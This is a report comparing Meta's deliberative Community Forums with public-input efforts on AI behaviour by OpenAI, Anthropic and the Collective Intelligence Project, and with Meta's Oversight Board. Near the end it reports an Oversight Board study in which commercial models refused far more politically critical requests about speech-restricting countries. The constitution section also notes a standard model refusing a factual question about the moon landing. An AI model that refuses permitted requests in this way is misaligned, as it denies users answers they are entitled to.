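# Meta's Community Forums compared with other public-input efforts on AI alignment

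## How do Meta's Community Forums work, and what have they found?

A company that releases an AI chatbot has to decide how the chatbot behaves, such as whether it may remember earlier conversations, whether it may play a romantic partner, and which sources it relies on when people disagree. So far, employees of a handful of firms have settled most of these questions for a very large number of users who had no say. Some of the firms have begun to ask the public. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, does so through Community Forums, in which a sample of ordinary people learns about a question, discusses it and then votes on proposals. The first forums, in 2022, dealt with social media and virtual reality, and since 2023 most have dealt with AI. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project have also run experiments.

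### How a forum runs

Since late 2022 the forums have used Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed in the 1980s. An ordinary poll records what people think about a subject they may never have considered before. Fishkin wanted to know what the same people would think if they had time to learn about the subject and discuss it, so he surveys a representative sample before and after they do so. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses such polls as a standard for acceptable persuasion by chatbots, reports that substantial shifts in average opinion are not uncommon and that participants measurably gain knowledge.

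*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) documents Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots in full. The polling firm YouGov first gave a baseline survey to 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and asked whether they would like to join an online discussion. About a third said yes. Of these, 3,974 received an invitation, and another 1,502 went into a control group that did not deliberate. Participants got briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Over a weekend in October, they met by video in small groups and questioned panels of experts. Participants and the control group then answered the survey again. The process was completed by 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group.

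Stanford's software runs the small groups without a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) explains that the organisers vet the arguments beforehand so that the conversation needs little steering. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue, and a turn lasts at most 45 seconds when others are waiting. The software prompts people who have stayed quiet and intervenes when someone is uncivil. The group is not asked to reach agreement, but it can vote to move on to the next proposal, and near the end it drafts and ranks its questions for the experts.

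A reporter for the online magazine Democracy Technologies sat in on the 2023 forum and found the discussions uneven. Many participants did not realise that they could end their 45-second speaking turns early, so groups sat in silence. Some kept their cameras off and said nothing, despite repeated prompts. Other groups had a real discussion. Attendance records in Gelauff and colleagues show that the average person spent about two of the scheduled 3.8 hours in the small-group rooms. That is more thought than a survey gets, but much less than "a weekend of deliberation" might suggest. The lack of a human moderator may matter less than one would expect. In a Finnish experiment by Grönlund and colleagues, which the platform's developers cite, people shifted their opinions by similar amounts whether they met in person, by video with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one.

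Meta shared the work with outside organisations, which matters for interpreting the results. Meta picked the four countries. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, directed the process. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. Democracy Technologies reported that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics jointly with the Stanford researchers. Meta says a suitable topic should be significant, difficult, and broad enough to affect more than one product.

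The forums' funding is less well documented. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, count Meta among the companies that have commissioned such deliberations, and Meta writes that it invests in the forums. Participants receive money for their time, but the 2023 report contains no budget or statement of funding.

Participants deliberate and vote on a restricted set of proposals that the organisers fixed in advance. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies this as a general limit of the method. The 2023 list had 38 proposals, and their wording mattered quite a lot.

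### Six forums in four years

| Forum | Date | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation | 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | 257 |
| Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | December 2022 | 32 countries | over 6,300 |
| Generative AI (chatbots) | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 |
| Generative AI (agents) | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
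| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents | November 2025 | India, US | 503 |
| AI wearables | November 2025 | India, US | 550 |

Meta ran the climate forum as a pilot with the Behavioural Insights Team to test whether such a panel could advise it on misleading posts. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) called the signs encouraging and announced the larger programme.

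Meta brought in Stanford for its forum on the metaverse, or virtual-reality worlds, which remains by far its largest. Participants considered 56 proposals, many of them about private, members-only spaces, where privacy can conflict with protecting users. Deliberation moved participants towards protection, raising support for giving the platform's owner access to video from such spaces from 59% to 71%, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. But only 43% supported a penalty as harsh as removing a space after repeated bullying. Most participants (79%) were confident that Meta would take the results seriously, although the company had not committed to following them.

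### What people said about chatbots in 2023

The 2023 forum was the first on how Meta's AI should behave. Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table shows the percentage of participants who favoured each of eight proposals after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 30.2 | 24.7 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
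| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 77.6 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 74.5 |
| The same, if the user can also see and delete the history | 83.4 | 81.4 | 87.8 | 78.0 |
| Use online activity to personalise the chatbot | 65.0 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
| The same, with the user's permission | 83.2 | 58.4 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, without romance | 78.2 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 72.8 |
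| Allow any use, including romance, if the user is informed | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Allow any use within legal bounds, informed or not | 63.7 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 41.8 |

Whether people accept a chatbot that knows a lot about them depends mostly on whether it asked permission. In the United States, support for drawing on a user's online activity rises from 43.4% to 70.6% when the user has given permission, and in Germany it rises from 32.1% to 58.4%. Countries still differ, and when permission isn't mentioned, Brazilians are twice as likely as Germans to accept the use of online activity.

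The last two rows show that support can depend on a proposal's wording, so a company could choose which figure to quote. Nearly 64% of Brazilian participants supported letting people use a chatbot in any legal way, whether or not they were informed. Support was 26 points lower for a proposal that mentioned romantic relationships, even though it required that users be informed. Legal uses presumably include romance, so either many participants hadn't thought of it when they backed the general freedom, or they thought the two proposals were about different things.

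Participants also became more positive about AI in general. The share of Americans who said it has a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and the share rose in the other three countries too, most of all in Spain (65.8% to 74.6%). It's hard to tell whether the forum caused this, because the report's control-group comparison covers the policy proposals but not this question. Over the same period, the share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something like it rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some of them may have tried a chatbot and liked it.

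### How much of the change came from deliberation?

People change their answers between two surveys for all sorts of reasons. They read the news, or the first survey sets them thinking, or they were never sure to begin with. The control group exists to measure this. Subtract its change from the participants' change, and what remains is the estimated effect of the forum, known as the difference in differences:

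effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Take the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed. American participants began at an average of 5.11 and ended at 4.15, a fall of almost a full point. But the American control group also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77, without any briefing or discussion. The effect of the forum is therefore −0.595, and more than a third of the apparent change would probably have happened anyway. In Brazil participants went from 5.08 to 4.02 while the control group edged up from 5.75 to 5.85, which gives −1.148, the largest effect in the whole forum. (Both effects come from unrounded averages, so the figures here reproduce them only approximately.)

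Without a control group, the German results would have been misleading. Participants' ratings of the same proposal fell by 0.91, a change that is significant by the strictest test in the report. But the control group's ratings also fell, by 0.45, and the difference of 0.46 between the two groups is not statistically significant.

Chang and colleagues make this comparison for 36 proposals in each of the four countries, 144 tests in all. Thirty are significant at the 5% level: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If the forum had changed nobody's mind, and if the tests were independent, about seven would be expected to reach that level by chance. Ten of the thirty are also significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce one or two.

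The forum did change opinions on some questions, but it is harder to say which ones, because the report mentions no correction for the number of tests and a handful of the thirty significant results are probably flukes. The tests also aren't independent. The same people answered all the questions, and someone who turns against one use of personal data is likely to turn against another, so false positives tend to occur in clusters. The evidence of a general shift is thin for the United States, which had four significant effects when about two would be expected by chance. The proposal on past conversations is the best candidate for a real effect, since its effect was significant in three countries and in the same direction in the fourth.

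The control group may also not have been comparable to the group that deliberated. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the assignment to the two groups as random, but only 39% of the people invited to deliberate completed the process, against 74% of the control group, and random assignment can't guarantee that the people who remain are alike. In Germany the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated. On romantic uses of chatbots, German participants started more than a point below the control group, and their significant shift (0.601) closed over half of that gap. The largest German effect was 1.009, on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own national organisations, and about half of it came from a fall in the control group. Both results could still be right, but they deserve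 less confidence than their statistical significance suggests.

The other 114 tests showed no significant effect, including some of those that matter most for policy. The forum had no detectable effect in any of the four countries on support for using online activity, with or without permission. In Germany, support for using it with permission was 58.6% before the forum and 58.4% after. An ordinary poll would have produced the same finding about consent with much less effort.

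Stanford's researchers respond that an opinion people still hold after hearing the counterarguments is worth more than one they hold without having heard them, even if the average stays the same. That seems fair but limited. Goyal and colleagues add some evidence that many people can change their views without moving the average. For the 2022 and 2023 forums, they measured how far people kept their places relative to one another. This ranking stays the same if everyone moves one point in the same direction, but it changes if supporters and sceptics switch sides, even though the average may not move. On 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, the ranking changed more among participants than in the control group. People were changing their minds in both directions, though the ranking can't show whether they did so for good reasons.

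### Agents and glasses: 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Meta took the programme to India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and changed the subject from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) treats these as five separate deliberations with a joint control group of 1,033. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially where users can see and control what happens. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they preferred agents that adapt to the local culture over standardised ones, and they liked human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

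The support for human-like AI contrasts with the 2023 results, when only Spain had a majority in favor of human-like chatbots (53.7%) and Germany stayed below 40%. Meta had also changed the countries, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the public grew more comfortable in a year. The new countries were more enthusiastic about AI: after deliberating, 88.7% of participants in Nigeria, 87.8% in Turkey and 83.1% in India said it had a positive impact on their lives. South Africans were less positive, at 63.8%, and deliberation barely changed their views.

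Only the United States offers something like a repeated measurement. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab puts the share of American participants who saw a positive impact at 49.8% before the 2023 forum and 38.2% before the wearables forum of November 2025. Deliberation raised the figure both times, to 54.4% and then to 47.2%. Even after two days of briefing and discussion, in other words, the Americans of 2025 were less positive than those of 2023 had been before they started. (The report's text puts the fall between the two final figures at 9.7 points; its own table gives 7.2.)

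The wearables forum dealt mainly with AI glasses, which can record whatever the wearer sees. Among the 319 American participants, support for letting the wearer control when the AI processes the surroundings, and having it capture only on command, rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Opposition to glasses that automatically select what to capture rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Most participants (80.4%, up from 62.7%) wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules. In public places, most would leave the decision to individuals, but support for having no rules at all fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

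Some of these changes overstate how much opinion shifted. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public grew by 7.3 points, but the share who answered "don't know" fell by 7.4 and the average rating hardly changed. Undecided people had picked a side, and few others had switched. The forum had a control group, but the American report uses it only to check that the two groups were alike at the start. Its before-and-after figures therefore lack the correction that reduced the 2023 results.

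The other event of November 2025 was the Industry-Wide Forum, convened by Stanford, in which Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, among those who vetted the briefing materials. Participants favoured agents for low-risk chores and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but they became more open to the risky uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* notes that they also wanted agents to fit their culture by asking users directly, rather than guessing from their location or language. Participants in the 2023 forum had expressed much the same preference about chatbots and personal data.

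Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader agenda. It may not have happened yet. The lab's call for papers for a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, listed only the 2025 forum, and neither Stanford nor Meta appears to have published results from a 2026 forum by early December.

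## How do OpenAI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gather public input?

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which helped vet the briefing materials for the Industry-Wide Forum, has also worked directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 it began running "alignment assemblies", its term for any process that brings public input into AI development. Some of these are websites where people vote.

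The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran a public-input exercise in June 2023 to find out which risks from language models the public wanted AI companies to deal with first. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", which presumably means that it promised to listen. According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants chose between two statements at a time, each finishing a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They could also add concerns. Enough of these choices produce a ranking of people's worries, which could help a company decide which risks to measure but doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer any particular question.

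CIP's Global Dialogues are broader, with "thousands of people in over 70 countries" taking part, according to its *Global Dialogues Challenge*. That is more than twice as many countries as Meta's largest forum covered, but a few thousand people across 70 countries averages well under a hundred per country, too few to say much about most of them. CIP publishes the data for anyone to use, and in 2025 it held a competition for projects that used it. According to OpenAI's summary of the awards event, one OpenAI researcher moderated the panel and another was a judge. So people at OpenAI know the data well, though that doesn't mean it has changed a model.

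### OpenAI's ten grants

OpenAI began with research grants. In May 2023 it announced Democratic Inputs to AI, which drew nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose ten teams, and each received $100,000. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the teams were to design and test methods that would let the public decide rules for AI. They tested their methods on real questions, but OpenAI had not promised to adopt any of the answers.

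Collective Dialogues looked for policies that opposing groups could all accept. Participants deliberated, AI generated policy clauses, experts curated them, and people voted on the result. With American participants, every resulting guideline had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. But in each session, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions at all, and the majority outvoted them.

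Generative Social Choice produces a short list of positions that shows both the range of opinion and any common ground, using mathematical theory to balance the two. A minority that loses every vote in Collective Dialogues might have its position included on such a list. But a company that needs one default setting for its chatbot still has to choose from the list itself.

In January 2024, OpenAI drew several lessons from the ten projects. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI suggested that a process should capture people's more stable values and also run often enough to notice real changes. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about AI models' behaviour in general. Most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. A team from Rappler,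 a Philippine news organisation, also found that speech-recognition software struggled to transcribe Tagalog and other Filipino languages.

Participants were also nervous about letting AI help write policy, but the Collective Dialogues team found that they still trusted a process in which experts or voters had the final say. OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in the company's models.

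### The survey on the Model Spec

By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

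OpenAI had each participant review between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably disagree. For every prompt, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then told a reasoning model to rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and compared the two rankings. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

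The 80% figure measures agreement with the Model Spec only indirectly, through an AI model's reading of it. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that earlier training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and tested whether it brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants wanting a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the responses of a million people. OpenAI did not ask participants whether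 the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, reports that OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred a proposal to allow erotica. OpenAI uses "clarification" to mean a change that makes the text clearer without altering the underlying principle.

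OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and nobody asked them to consider what happens when a chatbot writes targeted political messages for millions of people, or how erotica might affect children's safety. OpenAI's reviewers did consider such risks. Meta's forums try to address this problem by giving participants the arguments against each proposal before they vote.

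In January, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released more of the survey data. Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and written their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts, and some of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, while another is to include the Islamic context.

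The researchers scored new answers against these criteria and asked 982 people to rank the answers. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they predict average opinion much better than individual preferences. OpenAI released the criteria as a research dataset and a tool for diagnosing model behavior, and noted that they represent the participants' views, not its own.

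OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still lists collective alignment among the company's investments and attributes many changes in the Model Spec to public feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI appears to have published nothing further about the Collective Alignment team by early December.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

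Public opinion can shape a model more directly at Anthropic, because the company trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written set of principles. In its Constitutional AI method, a model compares possible responses and chooses the one that better fits a principle, and further training favours responses like it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. CIP's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes the experiment as another alignment assembly.

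Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region, though the recruitment firm's tools didn't let them balance it by race. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

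Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements (or all of them, if there were fewer) before adding their own, which reduced repetition and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

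The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, leaving 275. They also removed some requests that a constitution couldn't fulfill, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to report anything.

To choose among the rest, the researchers wanted statements with support across different camps. Polis groups people who vote alike, and here it found two groups. Each statement *s* then gets a score for "group-aware consensus" (GAC), which is the estimated probability that a member of each group agrees with it, multiplied across the groups:

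GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2)

With more groups, there would be more terms to multiply. Suppose that one group has 800 members and the other has 200, and that they vote on two invented statements:

| Statement | Agree, group of 800 | Agree, group of 200 | Agree overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 86% | 87.6% | 0.88 × 0.86 = 0.76 |
| B | 98% | 55% | 89.4% | 0.98 × 0.55 = 0.54 |

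Statement B is more popular overall, but statement A has the higher score, because multiplying keeps the large group from outvoting the small one.

The lowest score that got a statement into the public constitution was 0.723, which a statement reaches if, for example, about 85% of each group agrees with it. The researchers did not choose this cutoff in advance. It depended on the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 there and worked down the public's list until they had 95 too, so that the training method, which they had not modified, would be more likely to work.

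Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

### How the two models differed

The public constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half of their concepts. The public one had more about objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended more than Anthropic's to describe what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

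The clearest difference between the models was in social bias. The researchers tested them with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, which a biased model tends to answer with a stereotype. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the new principle. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so it's unclear how well the result would hold up if they repeated the training.

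The two models performed about equally on most of the other tests. To measure helpfulness and harmlessness, people chatted with two models at once and picked the better response. The researchers converted these choices into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess, and set the score of an existing model, Claude Instant 1.2, at zero.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
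| Language and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The difference in harmlessness favours the standard model and is only just statistically significant. It's also small, since under the usual Elo formula a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's own table labels this row "harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.)

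On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers resembled those of Americans slightly less than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum, even though a broadly representative group of Americans had written its principles. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. That makes sense if the public wanted an impartial chatbot, since people can hold strong political views without wanting a chatbot to share them. The public model answered questions of fact more readily. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

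None of these tests directly measures how closely a model follows its constitution, and the researchers say they don't yet have a way to measure this.

### What reached Claude

The public model was a research experiment, but Anthropic added one principle from the public constitution to the constitution it used for its products. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, released with the models in March 2024, reports that this principle tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic credits it with lowering stereotype bias. This is a clear but small case of uptake, meaning a change in a model, product or policy that outsiders can trace to public input. The public constitution contained 95 ideas, roughly half of them new, and Anthropic names only one that it adopted. Most of Claude's principles were still those Anthropic had published in May 2023, before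 the experiment.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a new document. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) argues that a model needs to understand the reasons for its values to use good judgement in unfamiliar situations, so the document consists mostly of explanation. Anthropic sought feedback on it from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) name 16 external commenters, including a Catholic bishop, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and the philosopher Will MacAskill. They also list feedback from three of the Anthropic researchers behind the 2023 experiment, but mention no vote, survey or panel of the public.

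Anthropic has since consulted more widely. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform the constitution. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. These conversations can evidently produce useful ideas, but the participants are there for their expertise and aren't a sample of the public.

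In a March 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. They had accepted an invitation to take part and were not asked to choose Claude's principles. The 2023 experiment had only about 1,000 participants, but they wrote and voted on rules that Anthropic then used to train a model.

### The efforts side by side

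| Effort | Question asked | Participants | Method | Output | Contact with the model or product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–2025 | How should Meta's platforms, chatbots, agents and glasses work? | 257 to over 6,300 per forum | Mostly a survey before and after briefing and discussion | Levels of support for fixed proposals | Advice to Meta |
| CIP's assembly with OpenAI, 2023 | Which AI risks should come first? | Members of the public | Choices between pairs of statements | Ranked concerns | OpenAI as "committed audience" |
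| CIP's Global Dialogues | What do people want from AI? | Thousands in over 70 countries | Collecting responses worldwide | Open dataset | No direct contact |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023–2024 | How could the public help decide rules for AI? | Ten teams, which recruited their own participants | Grants for experiments | Prototypes, code and lessons | Collective Alignment team |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | Which answers to contested prompts are best? | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranking answers and giving reasons | Proposed changes and a dataset | Edits to the Model Spec after internal review |
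| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | What rules should a chatbot follow? | 1,002 American adults | Statements and votes on Polis | Public constitution and a research model | One principle in Claude 3's constitution |

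## Must a company act on what the public says?

In every effort described so far, the company makes the final decision. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, can order the company to restore a post or take one down, and Meta has to comply. The Board is not a forum for public deliberation, and it rules on posts rather than on how chatbots behave. But it is the only body in this comparison whose decisions are binding, so it gives some idea of what a company is willing to promise.

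### A board that can overrule Meta

Facebook (now Meta) announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the company's failure to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The Board took its first cases in October 2020. Its charter commits the company to carry out the Board's decisions on content promptly. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) adds that the Board can ask for a decision to cover copies of the same post, and that Facebook will do so where technically and operationally feasible.

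Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling, though it can decide not to add more. The trust set up a separate company, which hires the staff and holds the members' contracts.

Meta chose the first co-chairs, and together they picked the other original members. Since then, the Board has selected its own new members. Under the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a committee proposes candidates, the full Board votes on them, and managers of the trust's company formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in all. The charter (Oversight Board, 2023) allows members to be removed for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

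Cases usually come from users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals, although Meta can refer cases too. A committee of Board members selects a few based on criteria such as importance and value as precedent. A panel then examines whether Meta's decision was consistent with the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) gave the panel size as five. The public can comment, and the rest of the Board reviews the panel's draft before publication. The ruling binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law.

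The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta only has to reply to these publicly, within 60 days according to the Board or 30 days according to Meta's own FAQ. In a September 2026 case, the Board ruled that Facebook must remove two deepfakes, one of a Muslim campaigner and one of a local councillor in Scotland (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta must obey that ruling, but it can reject all nine recommendations that came with it.

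A company would understandably be more willing to be bound by a ruling on one post, which affects it very little, than by a new rule that can affect billions of posts. Axios reported in 2019 that Facebook would decide through its own policy process whether to apply a ruling to similar cases.

### How much influence the Board has

Meta accepts most of the Oversight Board's recommendations anyway. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's staff ask Meta for proof and publish their own assessment. The Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), reports that 60% of more than 250 were "implemented or in progress". That figure is probably out of date, since Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*,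 counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. An appendix by Meta lists the status of 89 recommendations in the second half of that year: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and 2 with no further updates.

Some of these changes have had a measurable effect. Meta used to remove many posts, including news reports, that contained the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely "martyr") near the name of someone it had designated as dangerous. The Board advised against this, and Meta adopted most of its advice. The daily number of posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%, according to the Board's data team. But Meta has not published the data the Board asked for on how accurately it enforces its rules against violence and incitement.

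A harder test came in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board sharply criticised the changes in April. Meta then asked the Board for an advisory opinion on expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, to other countries. According to Turner, the opinion was to cover the factors Meta should consider in the roll-out, a narrower question than whether to go ahead with it.

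In March, CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026) reported the Board's criticism of the expansion and suggested that the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checkers. FinanzNachrichten's *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026) reported that by September Meta was planning tests in 16 more countries. The Board gave its opinion after what was probably the largest policy change of its lifetime, and Meta went ahead with the change.

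The Board's future is also uncertain. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding, was referring fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. In May the Board announced $13 million in new money, which Reuters reported would keep it running through 2028. In 2024 Meta had committed at least $30 million a year. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Meta had so far transferred only half of the 2028 money. The trust protects the Board from punishment for a particular ruling, but can't protect it if Meta loses interest.

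The Board's formal role in AI is small. It can rule on AI-generated posts, as it did with the deepfakes, and Meta now labels AI-generated content partly because the Board recommended it. But the Board can review only content and accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, not what Meta's chatbot tells a user in a private conversation.

The Board would like to do more. In July 2026 it published a study of ten commercial models from six providers. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* reports that the models refused 34% of politically critical requests about countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that protect it better. In October the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). But working for other AI companies would require changes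 to the Board's legal documents, and Tolomia reported in May that Meta had not moved forward with them.

Even with a wider remit, the Board would not let the public decide. Its 21 members are experts and civic leaders chosen for their knowledge and judgement, while a Community Forum tries to recruit people who resemble the population. Meta has given the Board binding power but asks the forums only for advice.

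### When Facebook let its users vote

Facebook went further between 2009 and 2012, when it let users vote on changes to its main policy documents and promised to follow the result if more than 30% of active users took part.

Turnout in Facebook's user votes never came close to the 30% threshold. In the first vote, in April 2009, about 0.3% of some 200 million users took part, and roughly three-quarters of them preferred Facebook's new documents to the old ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that Facebook decided to ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* added that the company would lower the threshold for future votes, but it was still 30% in 2012. That June, 342,632 of 900 million users voted, a turnout of 0.04%, according to Silicon Republic's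 *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012).

The last vote, in December 2012, was on changes that included abolishing such votes. Schrage (2012) reported for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 668,872 people voted, and 589,141 of them (88%) wanted to keep the existing documents. Turnout was just under 0.07%. To bind the company, which had a billion users, the result would have needed about 300 million votes, roughly 450 times as many as it got. Facebook revised some of the changes after a week of user comments, then adopted them, ending users' right to vote.

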